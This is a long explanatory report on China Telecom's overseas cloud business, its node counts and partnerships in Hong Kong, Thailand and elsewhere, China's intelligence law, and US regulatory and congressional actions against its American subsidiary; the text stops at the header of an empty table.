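# Tianyi Cloud outside mainland China: overseas nodes, foreign governments and the export of AI computing

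## What Tianyi Cloud runs abroad, and its start in Hong Kong

Tianyi Cloud (天翼云) is the cloud-computing business of China Telecom, one of China's three big state-owned telecommunications carriers. It rents out computing power, storage and software over a network, as Amazon Web Services and Alibaba Cloud do. Inside China it also trades as CTYun, and abroad it sells as eSurfing Cloud. China Telecom reported 120.7 billion yuan of revenue from its whole cloud business for 2025, according to the technology publication BTW Media. Tianyi Cloud's overseas business officially began with a launch in Hong Kong in June 2023, although China Telecom had already been selling cloud services outside the mainland.

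### Who owns it, and who signs the contract

The Chinese state owns the parent group through the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, which holds the state's stakes in the big central enterprises. Two companies in the group work together on the overseas cloud, and the heads of both spoke at the Hong Kong launch. Tianyi Cloud Technology Co., Ltd. develops the cloud platform and runs its Chinese site. China Telecom set it up on 1 July 2021, with registered capital of 4 billion yuan, to replace a cloud branch dating from 2012. China Telecom Global (CTG), a Hong Kong company, runs the group's international business.

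A foreign customer can easily miss which company it is dealing with. The usage agreement for Tianyi's Chinese site names Tianyi Cloud Technology as the operator, but states that a subsidiary may provide a given service, sign the contract and send the bill. Abroad, the seller may also be CTG or one of the group's regional companies. BTW Media found no proof that Tianyi Cloud Technology operates every international node or is the contracting party for each one.

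It matters which company signs the contract, because that company normally owes compensation when the service fails and has to help the customer leave when it ends. On 3 February 2026 Tianyi told users it was closing Yunxiao, one of its AI computing products. It would take no new orders or renewals from 25 March, and existing customers could stay only until 25 August. Tianyi was folding Yunxiao into Xirang, its platform for managing and scheduling computing power, rather than leaving the AI business, but customers who had built scripts and procedures around Yunxiao still had to move them.

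The choice of company also affects how directly Chinese law reaches the customer. Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret whatever they learn of it. Article 14 allows the intelligence agencies to ask organisations for the help they need. Under Article 28, people who obstruct the agencies risk a warning, up to 15 days' detention or prosecution. Tianyi Cloud Technology and its parent are mainland companies and are plainly subject to this law. CTG is less directly exposed, because the law is not among the national statutes that Hong Kong's Basic Law lists as applying in the city, but this offers little protection when a mainland parent can give CTG instructions.

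Foreign governments usually take Article 7 to mean that a Chinese carrier must hand over customer data on demand, wherever it is stored. US regulators used that reading in their case against China Telecom Americas, the group's US subsidiary. Beijing calls the reading a distortion, pointing to the words "in accordance with the law" and to Article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organisations. In March 2023, when the US Congress was questioning the head of TikTok, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China had never asked companies to provide data located abroad in breach of local law, and never would.

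The wording of the law doesn't settle the dispute. It doesn't mention customer data or foreign servers, so the foreign reading that it covers them is an inference from a very broad duty. But Article 10 lets the agencies operate outside China, and no article exempts data held in another country or requires a court to approve requests. Mao's assurance is therefore a statement of policy, which the government could change without amending the law. None of this is evidence that an agency has ever asked for a Tianyi customer's data abroad. If one did, the duty of secrecy in Article 7 would probably stop the company from telling the customer.

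### Hong Kong as the "first step"

Hong Kong is Chinese territory, but it has its own courts, currency and customs, and Chinese companies often count it as overseas. Tianyi held its "global launch" there on 16 June 2023 before more than 300 guests, according to the company's Chinese account (Tianyi Cloud, 2023). CTG's chief executive, Yin Jin, called it "the first step in our global expansion journey" in the English press release, which AAP republished as *eSurfing Cloud Announces to Embark on Global Expansion* (2023).

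Tony Wong, then Hong Kong's Government Chief Information Officer, gave an opening speech at the launch and joined the ceremony on stage. He described how Hong Kong used cloud technology to run the city and thanked Tianyi for choosing Hong Kong first. In the company's Chinese account, he was then confident that cooperation with the government would deepen, while in its English account the government itself was "seeking" deeper collaborations. Both accounts paraphrase him, and neither mentions a contract.

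The few customers presented at the ceremony were Chinese. China Merchants Group, a state-owned conglomerate with its head office in Hong Kong, sent a technology manager, Shan Jinxiao, who credited Tianyi's edge computing with helping the group build its own cloud. A deputy general manager of China Taiping, a state-owned insurer, also joined the ceremony, but neither account calls the insurer a customer. The best-known foreign company present was Intel, which sells chips to Tianyi. A later company article, Tianyi Cloud (2024), mentions a Hong Kong financial institution that uses the public cloud and a Hong Kong customer that moved from a public cloud to a private one, but names neither.

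That is a small sample, but it fits the sales pitch at the launch, which was about Chinese firms going abroad and foreign firms entering China. The headline customer numbers don't help much, because they don't separate out customers beyond the mainland. The June release claims 3.35 million enterprise customers, while AAP's *eSurfing Cloud Officially Launched in the Digital China Summit 2023* (2023), released seven weeks earlier, claims "over 2 million". The two presumably count different things.

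Yin also announced a data centre in Tseung Kwan O, a district in the east of Hong Kong. The English release describes it as the largest in Tseung Kwan O, but the Chinese release describes it as the largest in Hong Kong. On 7 December 2026 China Telecom opened what it calls its first large self-built AI data centre outside the mainland, according to the company's announcement, *China Telecom · Hong Kong AI Data Center Launches with Three Hubs* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026). The technology secretary, Sun Dong, said the centre was in Tseung Kwan O, according to *孙东：期待各界加速对接创科发展部署 建设香港成为国际人工智能枢纽* (Sina, 2026), so it is probably the project Yin announced three and a half years earlier.

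China Telecom plans a total capacity of more than 100 megawatts for the centre, which also connects to three stations where submarine cables come ashore. A data centre's size is usually given in megawatts of available electrical power. The planned total doesn't show how many AI chips are inside or how much capacity was ready on opening day.

At the ceremony Liu Ying, a vice president of China Telecom, said the company would invest more than HK$10 billion in Hong Kong during the current five-year plan, which runs to 2030. A Hong Kong news agency gave the sum in yuan, which would make it larger (香港新聞網's *香港AI智算中心揭幕 中國電信投逾百億布局數智版圖* (2026)). The money is for submarine cables and digital services as well as computing.

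### What came before 2023

"First step" is a generous description, because CTG had earlier built a public cloud with Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, under the name "Nebula Plan". An undated customer story from Huawei describes a platform to support data centres in Hong Kong, Singapore and more than 30 countries. Huawei credits it with doubling performance and cutting the total cost of ownership by 20%. Huawei also says it served "more than 10" Chinese enterprises, which is very few for a platform of that scale, even if CTG had other customers too.

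In June 2021, two years before the Hong Kong launch, China Telecom announced a "Tianyi Cloud international cloud-network platform" at an event in Shandong province. Tianyi Cloud (2021) reported that a Tianyi node was already running in Hong Kong, and that CTG had finished 30 nodes of its own overseas and set up 17 links to other companies' public clouds. These links let customers use computing that another provider owns and runs, over China Telecom's network, so CTG can sell more services without adding Tianyi servers.

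The 2023 launch mostly changed how China Telecom presented and sold an existing service. Tianyi now had an international website where foreign customers could order and manage services, and its marketing emphasized its own technology. It isn't clear whether Tianyi took over the sites that CTG had built with Huawei or started again with its own software. The difference would matter to some customers because several governments restrict Huawei equipment.

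### Nodes: kinds and counts

In September 2024 Tianyi said its overseas network had nine public-cloud nodes, more than 30 edge nodes and more than 200 content-delivery nodes. The three types do very different jobs, so a combined total would be misleading.

A public-cloud node is the full version, where customers can rent virtual machines (shares of a physical server that behave like separate computers), storage, databases and private networks. To be sure of staying online if a building loses power, a customer needs a second "availability zone", a separate site in the same region with its own power and network. BTW Media, citing Tianyi's own guidelines, says that some regions may offer only one zone and that a customer cannot move a virtual machine to another zone after buying it.

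Edge nodes are smaller sites close to users. They suit work where a delay of a few hundredths of a second matters, such as processing video from cameras or running online games. They have less spare capacity and usually offer fewer services, so a company would normally keep its main database elsewhere.

A content-delivery node does much less. When someone opens a video or a web page, the nearest node sends a stored copy. If it has none, it fetches one from the customer's main server and keeps it for the next visitor. This makes a website faster, but the customer can't run its business systems on the node. A provider can install a node as a few machines in another company's data centre, which is why node counts are so high.

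| Date of the count | Public-cloud nodes | Edge nodes | Content-delivery nodes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Hong Kong node online | 30 "own nodes", type not given | no figure | Tianyi Cloud |
| May 2023 | "more than 9" | 30 | more than 200 | AAP |
| September 2024 | 9 | more than 30 | more than 200 | Tianyi Cloud |

The node count was practically the same in May 2023, before the Hong Kong launch, as it was sixteen months later, after the global expansion had officially started. Tianyi may have enlarged existing sites instead of opening new ones, or its marketing staff may have reused an old figure. The node counts alone don't show which happened, and the 2024 article doesn't give the capacity of any node.

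It doesn't list the nine locations either, but it names Hong Kong, Singapore, Malaysia and Vancouver among the places where Tianyi had installed AI servers for rent, so some of the larger sites may be there. For content delivery, Tianyi Cloud's product documentation refers customers to a list of node locations and mentions Asia, the Americas, Europe and Africa. It also claims more than 2,000 such nodes in mainland China, about ten times the overseas figure.

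China Telecom publishes larger figures for the whole group, which are easy to confuse with the cloud figures. China.com's promotional article *中国电信亮相MWC26上海* (June 2026) lists 259 international network nodes and 15 directly run data centres. A network node passes traffic along, and a data centre may hold only other companies' machines, so neither figure shows in how many places a customer can rent a Tianyi server.

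### Public, dedicated and private cloud

Tianyi sells its cloud abroad in three forms, which differ in who shares the equipment and where it is located. In the public cloud, many customers share the same machines, and software keeps the customers separate. Tianyi Cloud lists nine standard public cloud products for overseas customers, from computing and storage to databases and security.

The dedicated cloud, built on software called CTStack, gives each customer its own physically separate equipment, and Tianyi adapts it to the customer's needs. For a private cloud, Tianyi delivers an international version of its iStack system as a single package of hardware, software and services. It also offers advice on meeting local rules. The private cloud equipment can be installed on the customer's premises.

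The private form may attract a bank or ministry that must keep its data in the country, because the data stays there and no Tianyi node is needed nearby. Whether people at Tianyi can still get into the system depends on who installs updates, who holds the administrator passwords and whether support staff connect from China. A buyer worried about the intelligence law would have to settle these points in the contract, including which China Telecom company is bound by them.

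### The "2+5+X" layout

China Telecom describes its infrastructure in formulas. The current domestic one is "4+4+31+X", which stands for four main bases in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia, four priority regions, sites in 31 province-level areas, and an open-ended number of smaller installations. An older version, "2+4+31+X+O", included an O for overseas. In May 2023 the company used "9+30+X+N", in which the 9 and 30 match the numbers of public-cloud and edge nodes it claimed at the time.

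The announcement of the Hong Kong AI centre in December 2026 introduces another global computing layout, "2+5+X", without defining it. If it follows the older pattern, it means two main hubs, five secondary ones and an open number of smaller sites. Hong Kong would then almost certainly be one of the two main hubs, since the announcement describes the new centre as central to the company's computing plans there. The other hub and the five secondary sites can only be guessed at. The change from nine to two and five does not necessarily mean a cut, because the new formula describes computing power for the whole group and may not count public-cloud nodes. The only direction the company gives for extending its AI computing is from Asia-Pacific to Europe.

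## Thailand and other Belt and Road markets

In late October 2026 China Telecom chose Bangkok for the first foreign launch of OneGrowth, its partnership programme for international business. CTG announced only two agreements with Thai operators, though a Chinese state carrier might expect a fairly easy start in Thailand. The country takes part in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure and trade projects abroad, and its government cloud already runs partly on Huawei's technology. One of the agreements is about satellite phones, and the company hasn't said what the other is about.

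### The Bangkok summit

Nearly 400 guests attended, according to the company's release, Media OutReach Newswire's *OneGrowth Makes its Overseas Debut* (2026). Chomparee Chompurat, a deputy permanent secretary at Thailand's Ministry of Digital Economy and Society, spoke for the government. In the company's paraphrase, Chomparee called AI vital to Thailand's growth and wanted more of it in farming, manufacturing, healthcare and public services. Chomparee also said that Thailand was strengthening its high-performance computing, cloud services and data centres, and looked forward to working more closely with foreign partners, "including China Telecom". These remarks were friendly and gave a practical reason for accepting a Chinese supplier, but they didn't commit the ministry to buying anything.

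Seven companies joined China Telecom on stage for the launch. AIS and True are Thailand's two biggest mobile operators. The others were Singtel of Singapore, NTT of Japan, ETL of Laos, the Malaysian satellite operator MEASAT and SenseTime, an AI company based in Hong Kong. A trade-press summary, Telecompaper's *China Telecom launches OneGrowth Initiative in APAC*, lists the same companies. Some of these partners could also compete with China Telecom. Bill Chang, who runs Singtel's data-centre business Nxera, spoke at the summit about building AI data centres and AI cloud services across Asia, which is much the same business CTG wants to develop.

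CTG signed separate memoranda of understanding with AIS and True. The True memorandum focuses on bringing Tiantong, China Telecom's satellite phone service, to Thailand. The company's satellite branch signed similar memoranda for Malaysia with MEASAT and Extend Networks. Satellite is further along than cloud in this part of Asia. Tiantong's direct-to-phone service had started in Laos by June, according to Media OutReach Newswire's *OneGrowth 2026* (2026), another company release.

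The subject of the AIS memorandum is harder to guess. AIS's deputy chief executive, Tee Seeumpornroj, talked at the summit about AI-ready data centres serving Thailand and the Mekong region, so the memorandum may involve computing. Even then, it wouldn't tie AIS to China Telecom. Tanner reports in *AIS and Huawei Cloud team for smart manufacturing* that AIS has also signed a memorandum with Huawei Cloud on private 5G and AI for factories.

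A launch, a memorandum, a running node and a government contract are very different commitments, so these deals are easy to overrate. Appearing at a launch requires almost nothing of a company. A memorandum records an intention but usually obliges nobody to buy or build. A running node means that someone has paid for equipment and customers can rent it. A government contract is the strongest commitment, because the state trusts the supplier with its own data or services.

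China Telecom's publicly known agreements in Thailand go no further than memoranda, and perhaps none of them covers cloud. *China Telecom IDC*, a listing by the network-data company Netify, shows a point of presence in Bangkok, a site where a carrier keeps equipment and connects to other networks. The listing includes two ranges of internet addresses, but it doesn't prove that anyone can rent a Tianyi server in the city. At the summit, CTG's chief executive, Yin Jin, listed AI data centres among five areas for cooperation in Asia-Pacific but did not announce one for Thailand.

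### What Thailand asks of a foreign cloud

Published accounts of the Thai rules cover licences, audits, local incorporation and data location. None mentions a ban on foreign state-owned providers.

A provider selling to private companies may first need a telecoms licence. The Thai regulator treats a cloud as a telecommunications service if the provider also supplies the connection to it, according to Chambers' *Cloud services telecommunication licensing in Thailand*. Running a data centre for other companies requires a "Type 1" licence (Chambers, *Telecommunications licensing and data centers in Thailand*). China Telecom's main selling point is offering cloud and network together, so it would probably need its own licence or a licensed partner. AIS and True are both licensed carriers.

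Thailand's cloud security standards came into force on 10 September 2026, about seven weeks before the summit. The country's National Cyber Security Committee had adopted them two years earlier, and they include a data-location requirement for systems with a "high" impact rating, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted NCSC Standards for the Maintenance of Cybersecurity in Cloud Computing Systems*. According to *New Regulations Aim to Improve Cybersecurity Training* (2024), by the law firm ILCT, every provider needs at least ISO/IEC 27001, an international certificate for managing information security, and the first level of STAR, a scheme run by an industry body, the Cloud Security Alliance. Outside assessors certify the provider in the first year and check it again in each of the next two.

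These certificates are unlikely to keep China Telecom out, because eSurfing Cloud is already in the STAR registry (Cloud Security Alliance, *Listings for China Telecom Global Limited*).

Government work is harder to win, because Thailand has been centralising it. In 2019 the cabinet approved a shared government cloud run by the state-owned CAT Telecom, according to BDE, the office of Thailand's national digital economy board. CAT Telecom merged with TOT in 2021 to form the state-owned National Telecom, which now runs the cloud. The government planned to put all cloud and data-centre purchasing by state agencies through this platform from 1 October 2025, according to the Bangkok Post's *Cloud First policy gets underway on Oct 1*. The digital minister expected to spend about 10 billion baht on the policy in its first year and to cut the state's cloud and data-centre costs by 30%. A foreign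 company that wants this business therefore has to get onto the central platform instead of selling to each ministry separately.

Another draft rule would limit agencies to a list of approved cloud providers. *Thailand Drafting Standards for Government-Engaged Cloud Service Providers* (2026), by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, describes the draft's three tiers: one for data that the state may disclose, one for personal and other protected data, and one for highly sensitive data such as national security systems. Providers in the top tier would have to offer a sovereign or hybrid cloud, as the digital ministry specifies. Applicants in every tier would have to disclose whether they keep data inside or outside Thailand. Public consultation ended on 27 December 2025, and the agency drafting the rule was then to consider changes.

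The draft requires every provider on the list to be a Thai legal entity, but the provider may be an authorised distributor of a foreign cloud. That would suit China Telecom well, because a Thai carrier could offer Tianyi Cloud to ministries under its own name if it met the other requirements for the tier.

Huawei already hosts Thai government data. National Telecom chose Huawei Cloud as one of the foundations of the government platform and gives its reasons in an undated case study, *Empowering Thailand's Digital Sovereignty*. Huawei has three data centres in Thailand, stores and processes all the platform's data there, and provides support in Thai around the clock. The case study is promotional, so its performance figures are weak evidence, but it is good evidence that a Thai state company will put government data on a Chinese cloud. China Telecom would need far more than a point of presence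 in Bangkok to compete on the same terms.

National Telecom treats "sovereignty" largely as keeping data in the country. This answers only part of the objection based on China's intelligence law, because data stored in Bangkok is still exposed if engineers in China can log in. National Telecom also relies on access controls and continuous auditing, but it says Huawei provides both, and an audit is much more reassuring when someone other than the supplier runs it.

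### OneGrowth and its customers

CTG started OneGrowth in Shanghai in June 2025. Partners exchange network resources with CTG, run projects jointly, look for customers together and share the profits, according to the launch release, *One Growth, Together for a Shared Future* (PR Newswire, 2025). For a cloud service, CTG would probably supply the platform and international cables, while the local operator would bring licences, sales staff and existing customers.

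China Telecom doesn't have many people abroad to do this alone. At the end of 2025, 2,139 of its 277,911 employees, less than 1%, worked in Hong Kong, Macau, Taiwan and its overseas branches, according to its *2025 Sustainability (ESG) Report*. That was slightly fewer than a year earlier. The company says it has branches in 53 countries and regions, which would average about 40 employees each, though many of them presumably work in Hong Kong.

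In December 2026 Yin said that OneGrowth had gathered more than 120 partners and served over 60,000 customers since its launch, according to the company's release, Media OutReach Newswire's *China Telecom Successfully Hosted the Conference on AI-Empowered Global Expansion* (2026). But at the launch eighteen months earlier, CTG had already claimed over 100 partners and over 60,000 international clients. OneGrowth therefore can't have brought in most of those customers, unless the company has changed how it counts them. The number of partners may have grown by about 20. These figures are rounded minimums, so there may have been some growth they don't show, but they give no sign of rapid expansion.

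The company doesn't say how many of the 60,000 are Chinese firms abroad and how many are local, or how many buy cloud services. Its publicity suggests that Chinese firms matter most. Yin gave the figures at a conference on helping Chinese companies expand abroad, where Liu Ying, a vice president of China Telecom, said the company wanted to be their preferred service provider. Zou Yongbing, an official from Guangdong province, hoped it would help more of the province's firms enter foreign markets "in clusters".

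A promotional text on the Chinese portal China.com (中华网) divides the international customers into foreign carriers, multinational companies and members of the public, who are mainly overseas Chinese. Foreign carriers may well bring in much of the network revenue, since they buy capacity in bulk. But most of the business customers for cloud are probably Chinese firms, and the launch in Singapore fits that guess.

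### Singapore, Indonesia and the Gulf

The same four levels of commitment help sort the deals in other countries. The table leaves out Huawei's work in Thailand. Nearly every entry is based on China Telecom's own announcements.

| Country | Deal or service | Commitment | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, Japan, Laos | Singtel, NTT and ETL, 2026 | Appearance at a launch | OneGrowth |
| Thailand | AIS, 2026 | Memorandum | Not given |
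| Thailand | True, 2026 | Memorandum | Satellite phones |
| Malaysia | MEASAT and Extend Networks, 2026 | Memoranda | Satellite phones |
| Singapore | Four Chinese-linked businesses, 2023 | Memoranda | Not given; signed at a cloud launch |
| Singapore, Malaysia | AI servers for rent, 2024 | Running equipment | Cloud |
| Indonesia | Unnamed automotive company, 2024 | System for one customer | Private cloud |
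| Oman | OmanEye, 2026 | Commercial trial | Video platform |
| Mali | "Digital Mali", 2024 | National project, terms not given | Not given |

Singapore was the first stop on eSurfing Cloud's promotional tour after the Hong Kong launch. More than 200 people attended the October 2023 event in person or online, according to PR Newswire's *Embrace the Future of Cloud and Network Towards Digitalisation* (2023). Four businesses signed memoranda: Feishu (the workplace software of TikTok's owner, ByteDance) and the Singapore operations of China Life, China Aviation Oil and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China. The guest speaker at the opening led the local association of Chinese enterprises. The company's account doesn't mention any Singaporean officials or any customers without Chinese ties.

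Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act lets companies send personal data abroad if the recipient protects it to a comparable standard, so private customers generally don't need a local node for legal reasons. Chinese firms may simply want a supplier they already use at home, with a direct network link to the mainland.

Data location matters more in Indonesia. Government Regulation 71 of 2019 requires public bodies to keep their systems and data in the country, unless the technology isn't available there, but lets most private companies keep theirs abroad. China Telecom's one publicised cloud customer there is in the private sector. In PR Newswire's *China Telecom Global participated in the 9th "Belt and Road Summit"* (2024), the company said it had designed a private cloud for an unnamed "major automotive company". Chinese and Japanese carmakers both have factories in Indonesia, so the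 customer could be another Chinese firm abroad or one won in the wider market.

In the same release, China Telecom mentions "Digital Mali", which it calls a national project. This is the closest thing to a government contract in the company's publicity for these markets. The company doesn't give a contract value or explain what it built, so the project may have been mostly network equipment, with no cloud services.

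In the Gulf, China Telecom is trying to sell to local customers as well as Chinese ones. At a technology fair in Dubai in October 2025, it introduced a cloud marketplace, a laptop that runs from the cloud and a service for controlling robots remotely, according to PR Newswire's *China Telecom Shines at GITEX Global 2025* (2025). It also took part in opening a UAE office, not a cloud site, for a consortium on satellite navigation, remote sensing and related technology. The only official the company named as visiting its stand was China's consul general.

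Oman is closer to having a working local service. By June 2026 a video platform called OmanEye had begun a commercial trial, and China Telecom said the international version of its video system was in use at several sites in Oman and the UAE. The company promotes such systems for city management and food-safety checks. They can also collect images of large numbers of people, but the announcement does not cover where the recordings are stored or who can watch them.

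China Telecom says it has four regional centres, in Central Asia, Asia-Pacific, the Middle East and Europe. In its December 2026 announcement, the company doesn't mention any cloud customer or site in Central Asia.

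## Restrictions by the United States and other governments

Unlike Thailand, the United States has been trying since 2021 to remove China Telecom from its networks, with only partial success. China Telecom Americas (CTA), the group's US subsidiary, lost its telecoms licence that year but kept equipment at ten sites. No government appears to have acted against Tianyi Cloud by name. Apart from export controls on AI chips, the US measures target CTA and its parent group, and none of those in force is a general ban on selling cloud services.

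### The 2021 order and what it left in place

Under Section 214 of the Communications Act, a company needs authority from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, to carry interstate or international traffic for the public. On 26 October 2021 the FCC revoked the authority of China Telecom Americas (CTA) and gave it 60 days to stop every service that depended on it. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats in Domestic Telecommunications Service* (2026) summarises the reasons. The FCC concluded that the Chinese government could exploit, influence and control CTA, and that no conditions on the licence would reduce the risk enough. It also found that CTA's network had misrouted large amounts of traffic, often for months, including some US government traffic. A federal appeals court upheld the order in 2022.

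The order stopped certain services, but CTA could still keep its routers, rent space in data centres, buy capacity from other carriers and sell internet connections to businesses. Section 214 generally covers only "common carrier" services, which a company offers to the public at large. The FCC currently interprets it as excluding internet-based services, and it does not cover renting out cloud servers either. The three big Chinese state carriers therefore "never fully left", according to Defense One (2026).

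The Commerce Department has a separate power to block deals involving technology from countries that Washington counts as foreign adversaries. In early 2025, near the end of the Biden administration, the government found that China Telecom's remaining US operations still posed a national security threat, according to a March letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). But CTA's sites were still running in May 2025.

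The committee, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, sent similar letters to the three carriers. It had information that China Telecom might still have points of presence, data-centre access and "cloud-related offerings" in the US, perhaps through affiliates. None of the carriers supplied what it asked for, so it issued subpoenas on 23 April 2025 and demanded full cooperation by 7 May, according to a Reuters story in BusinessWorld. China's embassy had earlier accused the US of suppressing Chinese companies under "false pretexts". The state-run *Global Times* quoted an expert who called the subpoenas political manipulation. Neither response addressed whether China Telecom still had equipment in the US. In late May, CTA's lawyers told the committee that it did.

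### What the House committee found

The House Select Committee on China published its conclusions in *Stranger Pings* on 4 August 2026. *Stranger Pings* draws on company records, eight sworn interviews with staff of the three carriers, scans of network equipment and several years of routing data. The records and interviews are the best evidence about CTA because they come from the company.

CTA listed ten active points of presence in seven metropolitan areas: Ashburn in Virginia, Chicago, Hillsboro in Oregon, Los Angeles, Miami, New York and San Jose. It said it owned only the network equipment at these sites, which were in data centres run by other companies. It had 35 active agreements for services involving US territory, with customers in industries including energy, mining and finance. According to one witness, about a quarter of its US transmission hardware still came from Huawei after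 CTA had replaced the rest with equipment from Ciena and Nokia.

Staff in China and Hong Kong do part of CTA's daily work. A call centre in Shanghai logs faults that customers report. Problems on international circuits go to Hong Kong or Beijing, and the US operations centre handles only those on domestic circuits. CTA's project managers enter new orders in an internal system, and Shanghai Telecom, another group company, carries them out without a separate contract. CTA's parent company also tells it to pause non-essential network changes during major Chinese holidays and events.

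CTA's shared support desks and holiday freezes make it hard to argue that it could refuse an instruction from its parent, which is subject to China's intelligence law, although both practices are common among international carriers and aren't sinister on their own. CTA's network also connects directly to the parent's main international network in Los Angeles and San Jose.

A bigger problem is that CTA keeps no traffic-flow logs of its own to show which addresses exchanged data, when and how much. Without them, CTA would struggle to tell whether someone at the parent had redirected traffic, and investigators can't reconstruct what happened. CTA says it has had no routing incidents since joining MANRS, an industry scheme for routing security. The committee replied that the scheme's public records are too thin to check this, and without logs CTA is badly placed to prove it.

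Beijing disputes the findings, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Beijing Contests House Salt Typhoon Report as Congress Weighs a Wider Cleanup*. A general denial casts little doubt on the details of CTA's sites and working methods, which came from CTA's documents and employees, but it casts more on the committee's suggestions of spying, which depend on inference.

### Cloud services and AI prompts

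Part II of the committee's report covers the services the carriers kept selling after the FCC acted. The three companies offer different combinations of four groups of services: internet transit and interconnection, data-centre space, private business networks, and the resale of equipment and support. Part II mentions connections to cloud services, but not Tianyi Cloud, eSurfing Cloud, or any virtual machines or storage rented out by CTA.

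Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Wants More FCC Oversight of Chinese Firms* (2026) summarises the finding as Chinese firms still providing "networking and cloud services", which goes further than the published evidence on CTA. The committee's 2025 suspicion may be right, and it has a classified annex, but it hasn't shown publicly that China Telecom runs a cloud in the United States.

The committee makes the broader claim that any AI "query, prompt, or output" crossing infrastructure these companies manage is potentially visible to Chinese intelligence. This is overstated for most chatbot traffic, because a user's browser or app normally encrypts a prompt before sending it, and only the AI company's server can decrypt it. A carrier in between can see the addresses at each end, the timing, the amount of data and often the name of the website, but not the text.

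Encryption has gaps. Microsoft researchers showed in 2025 that the size and timing of the encrypted packets in a chatbot's reply can reveal whether a conversation is about a particular topic. An intelligence agency could store encrypted traffic and try to decrypt it later. An attacker who diverts a website's traffic may also be able to trick a certificate issuer into issuing a certificate for a fake copy of the site, though issuers now check from several places on the internet to make this harder.

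The committee's warning applies much more strongly when a Chinese company runs the server. The server normally has to decrypt a prompt before the model can process it, so whoever controls the machine may be able to read the prompt. A customer who runs an AI model on Tianyi's servers therefore trusts China Telecom with far more than a customer whose encrypted traffic only crosses CTA's network does.

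### The 108,891 routing events

The committee's most striking number concerns the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to announce which internet addresses they can reach. Networks mostly accept these announcements without checking them. If one network wrongly announces another's addresses, its neighbours may send it the other network's traffic, which it can then inspect, lose or pass on.

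The committee searched routing records from January 2018 to May 2025 for Chinese or Hong Kong carrier networks that announced addresses normally belonging to US networks. It counted only cases that lasted at least an hour and that an independent source had also detected, and left out those where public records suggested permission. It found 108,891 such cases, involving at least 477 US networks.

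Each of the 108,891 events is one observation of a wrong route, not a separate attack, victim or campaign, and one mistake can produce many wrong routes. In April 2010, for example, a China Telecom data centre wrongly announced about 37,000 blocks of addresses in a single incident. The count also includes carriers beyond the three in the investigation. China Mobile's networks account for 4,213 events, less than 4% of the total, and the committee gives no figure for China Telecom.

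The events also don't prove espionage. The committee accepts that some may be configuration errors or poor management. Others may be legitimate, since companies lease blocks of addresses across borders and public records don't always show these leases. Even a false announcement shows only that a network offered a route. Proving espionage would take evidence that traffic followed the route and that someone copied it, which is why CTA's missing logs matter.

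To strengthen its case, the committee points to the timing of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that breached at least nine US telecoms companies, according to The Record's *Chinese telcos maintain deep US presence despite Salt Typhoon links*. The committee counted 1,305 routing events in September 2024, just before the campaign became public, and called this a massive surge. But the average for the whole period is about 1,220 a month. September 2024 may stand out more against the later years alone, though the published totals don't show whether it does.

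The timing evidence on CTA is also weak. Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company under US sanctions, connects directly to CTA's network. The committee compared how many routing announcements the two made in 145 fifteen-minute intervals that month, about a day and a half in all, and found a correlation of 0.53. Directly connected networks pass routing updates to each other, so some correlation is expected. The committee doesn't claim that CTA knowingly took part in an attack. The connection itself is better evidence of risk, because it gives a sanctioned company a route into US networks.

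### What is in force and what is only proposed

On 30 April 2026 the FCC proposed to act on what the 2021 order had left in place. Carr complained that many of the companies the FCC had barred still operated in the country or could do so (*Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, 2026). All three commissioners approved the proposal (FCC, 2026, press release). It had apparently not become a final rule by early December.

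The proposal would stop companies on the FCC's Covered List, a register of equipment and services that pose an unacceptable security risk, from using the automatic permission to provide domestic services that US carriers have had since 1999, though they could still apply individually. The FCC also suggested banning US carriers from interconnecting with listed companies without its approval, and asked whether the ban should extend to points of presence and data centres that the listed companies own or operate. CTA is on the list, and the proposal also covers companies under common ownership with those listed, so it would probably apply to Tianyi Cloud Technology and CTG without naming them.

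The effect of this on a cloud business is uncertain. The proposed rules concern traditional telecoms services, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes Limits on Section 214 Authority* (2026). A ban that covered data centres could cut the links that make a US server useful, but a narrower one might not affect ordinary internet connections. The FCC also asked whether to bar its licence holders from any "transaction or other dealings" in the US with carriers that had lost their international authority. Such a bar would affect much more of CTA's business.

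US telecoms groups mostly object to the wider bans. INCOMPAS (2026), which represents smaller carriers and data-infrastructure companies, supports ending the automatic permission. But it argues that the wider bans would move traffic with China to exchange points in London, Frankfurt, Singapore or Tokyo. It says connections would become slower and more expensive, US authorities would see less of the traffic, and US carriers abroad might face retaliation. INCOMPAS wants the ban to cover only direct contracts, with protection for carriers whose traffic reaches a listed company indirectly.

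This argument answers the routing concern well, because a Chinese network can announce a false route from abroad whether or not CTA has a rack in Los Angeles, and the committee concedes that FCC rules can't prevent that. The argument is weaker against the committee's other concern, equipment on US soil that depends on a Chinese parent company. Moving the meeting point to Singapore would at least take those routers out of US data centres. US authorities also can't lose much visibility from CTA's own records if CTA keeps no traffic logs.

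Two other industry groups oppose a broad ban. TIA (2026), which represents equipment makers, warned that a ban would significantly disrupt the technology market, and VON Coalition (2026), which represents internet-calling companies, questioned whether the FCC has the legal power to impose one. But FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, wants to stop US carriers from connecting with any infrastructure or services that listed companies own and operate.

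On 19 November 2026 the FCC voted to block China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom from direct access to US phone numbers, according to Mack's *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers* (2026). The vote also restricts providers that use Huawei and ZTE equipment, according to KFBK News Radio's *FCC Blocks Chinese Firms From U.S. Phone Number Access* (2026). The restrictions are meant to reduce robocalls and spying, and have little to do with renting servers.

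The parent group is also on two US lists of military companies. The Defense Department's list, last updated in June 2026, bars listed companies from Pentagon contracts. The Treasury Department's list restricts American investment in listed companies' securities. Neither list prohibits ordinary US businesses from buying cloud services from China Telecom, though those businesses' lawyers might well advise against it.

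| US measure | Date | Status | What it means for cloud services |
|---|---|---|---|
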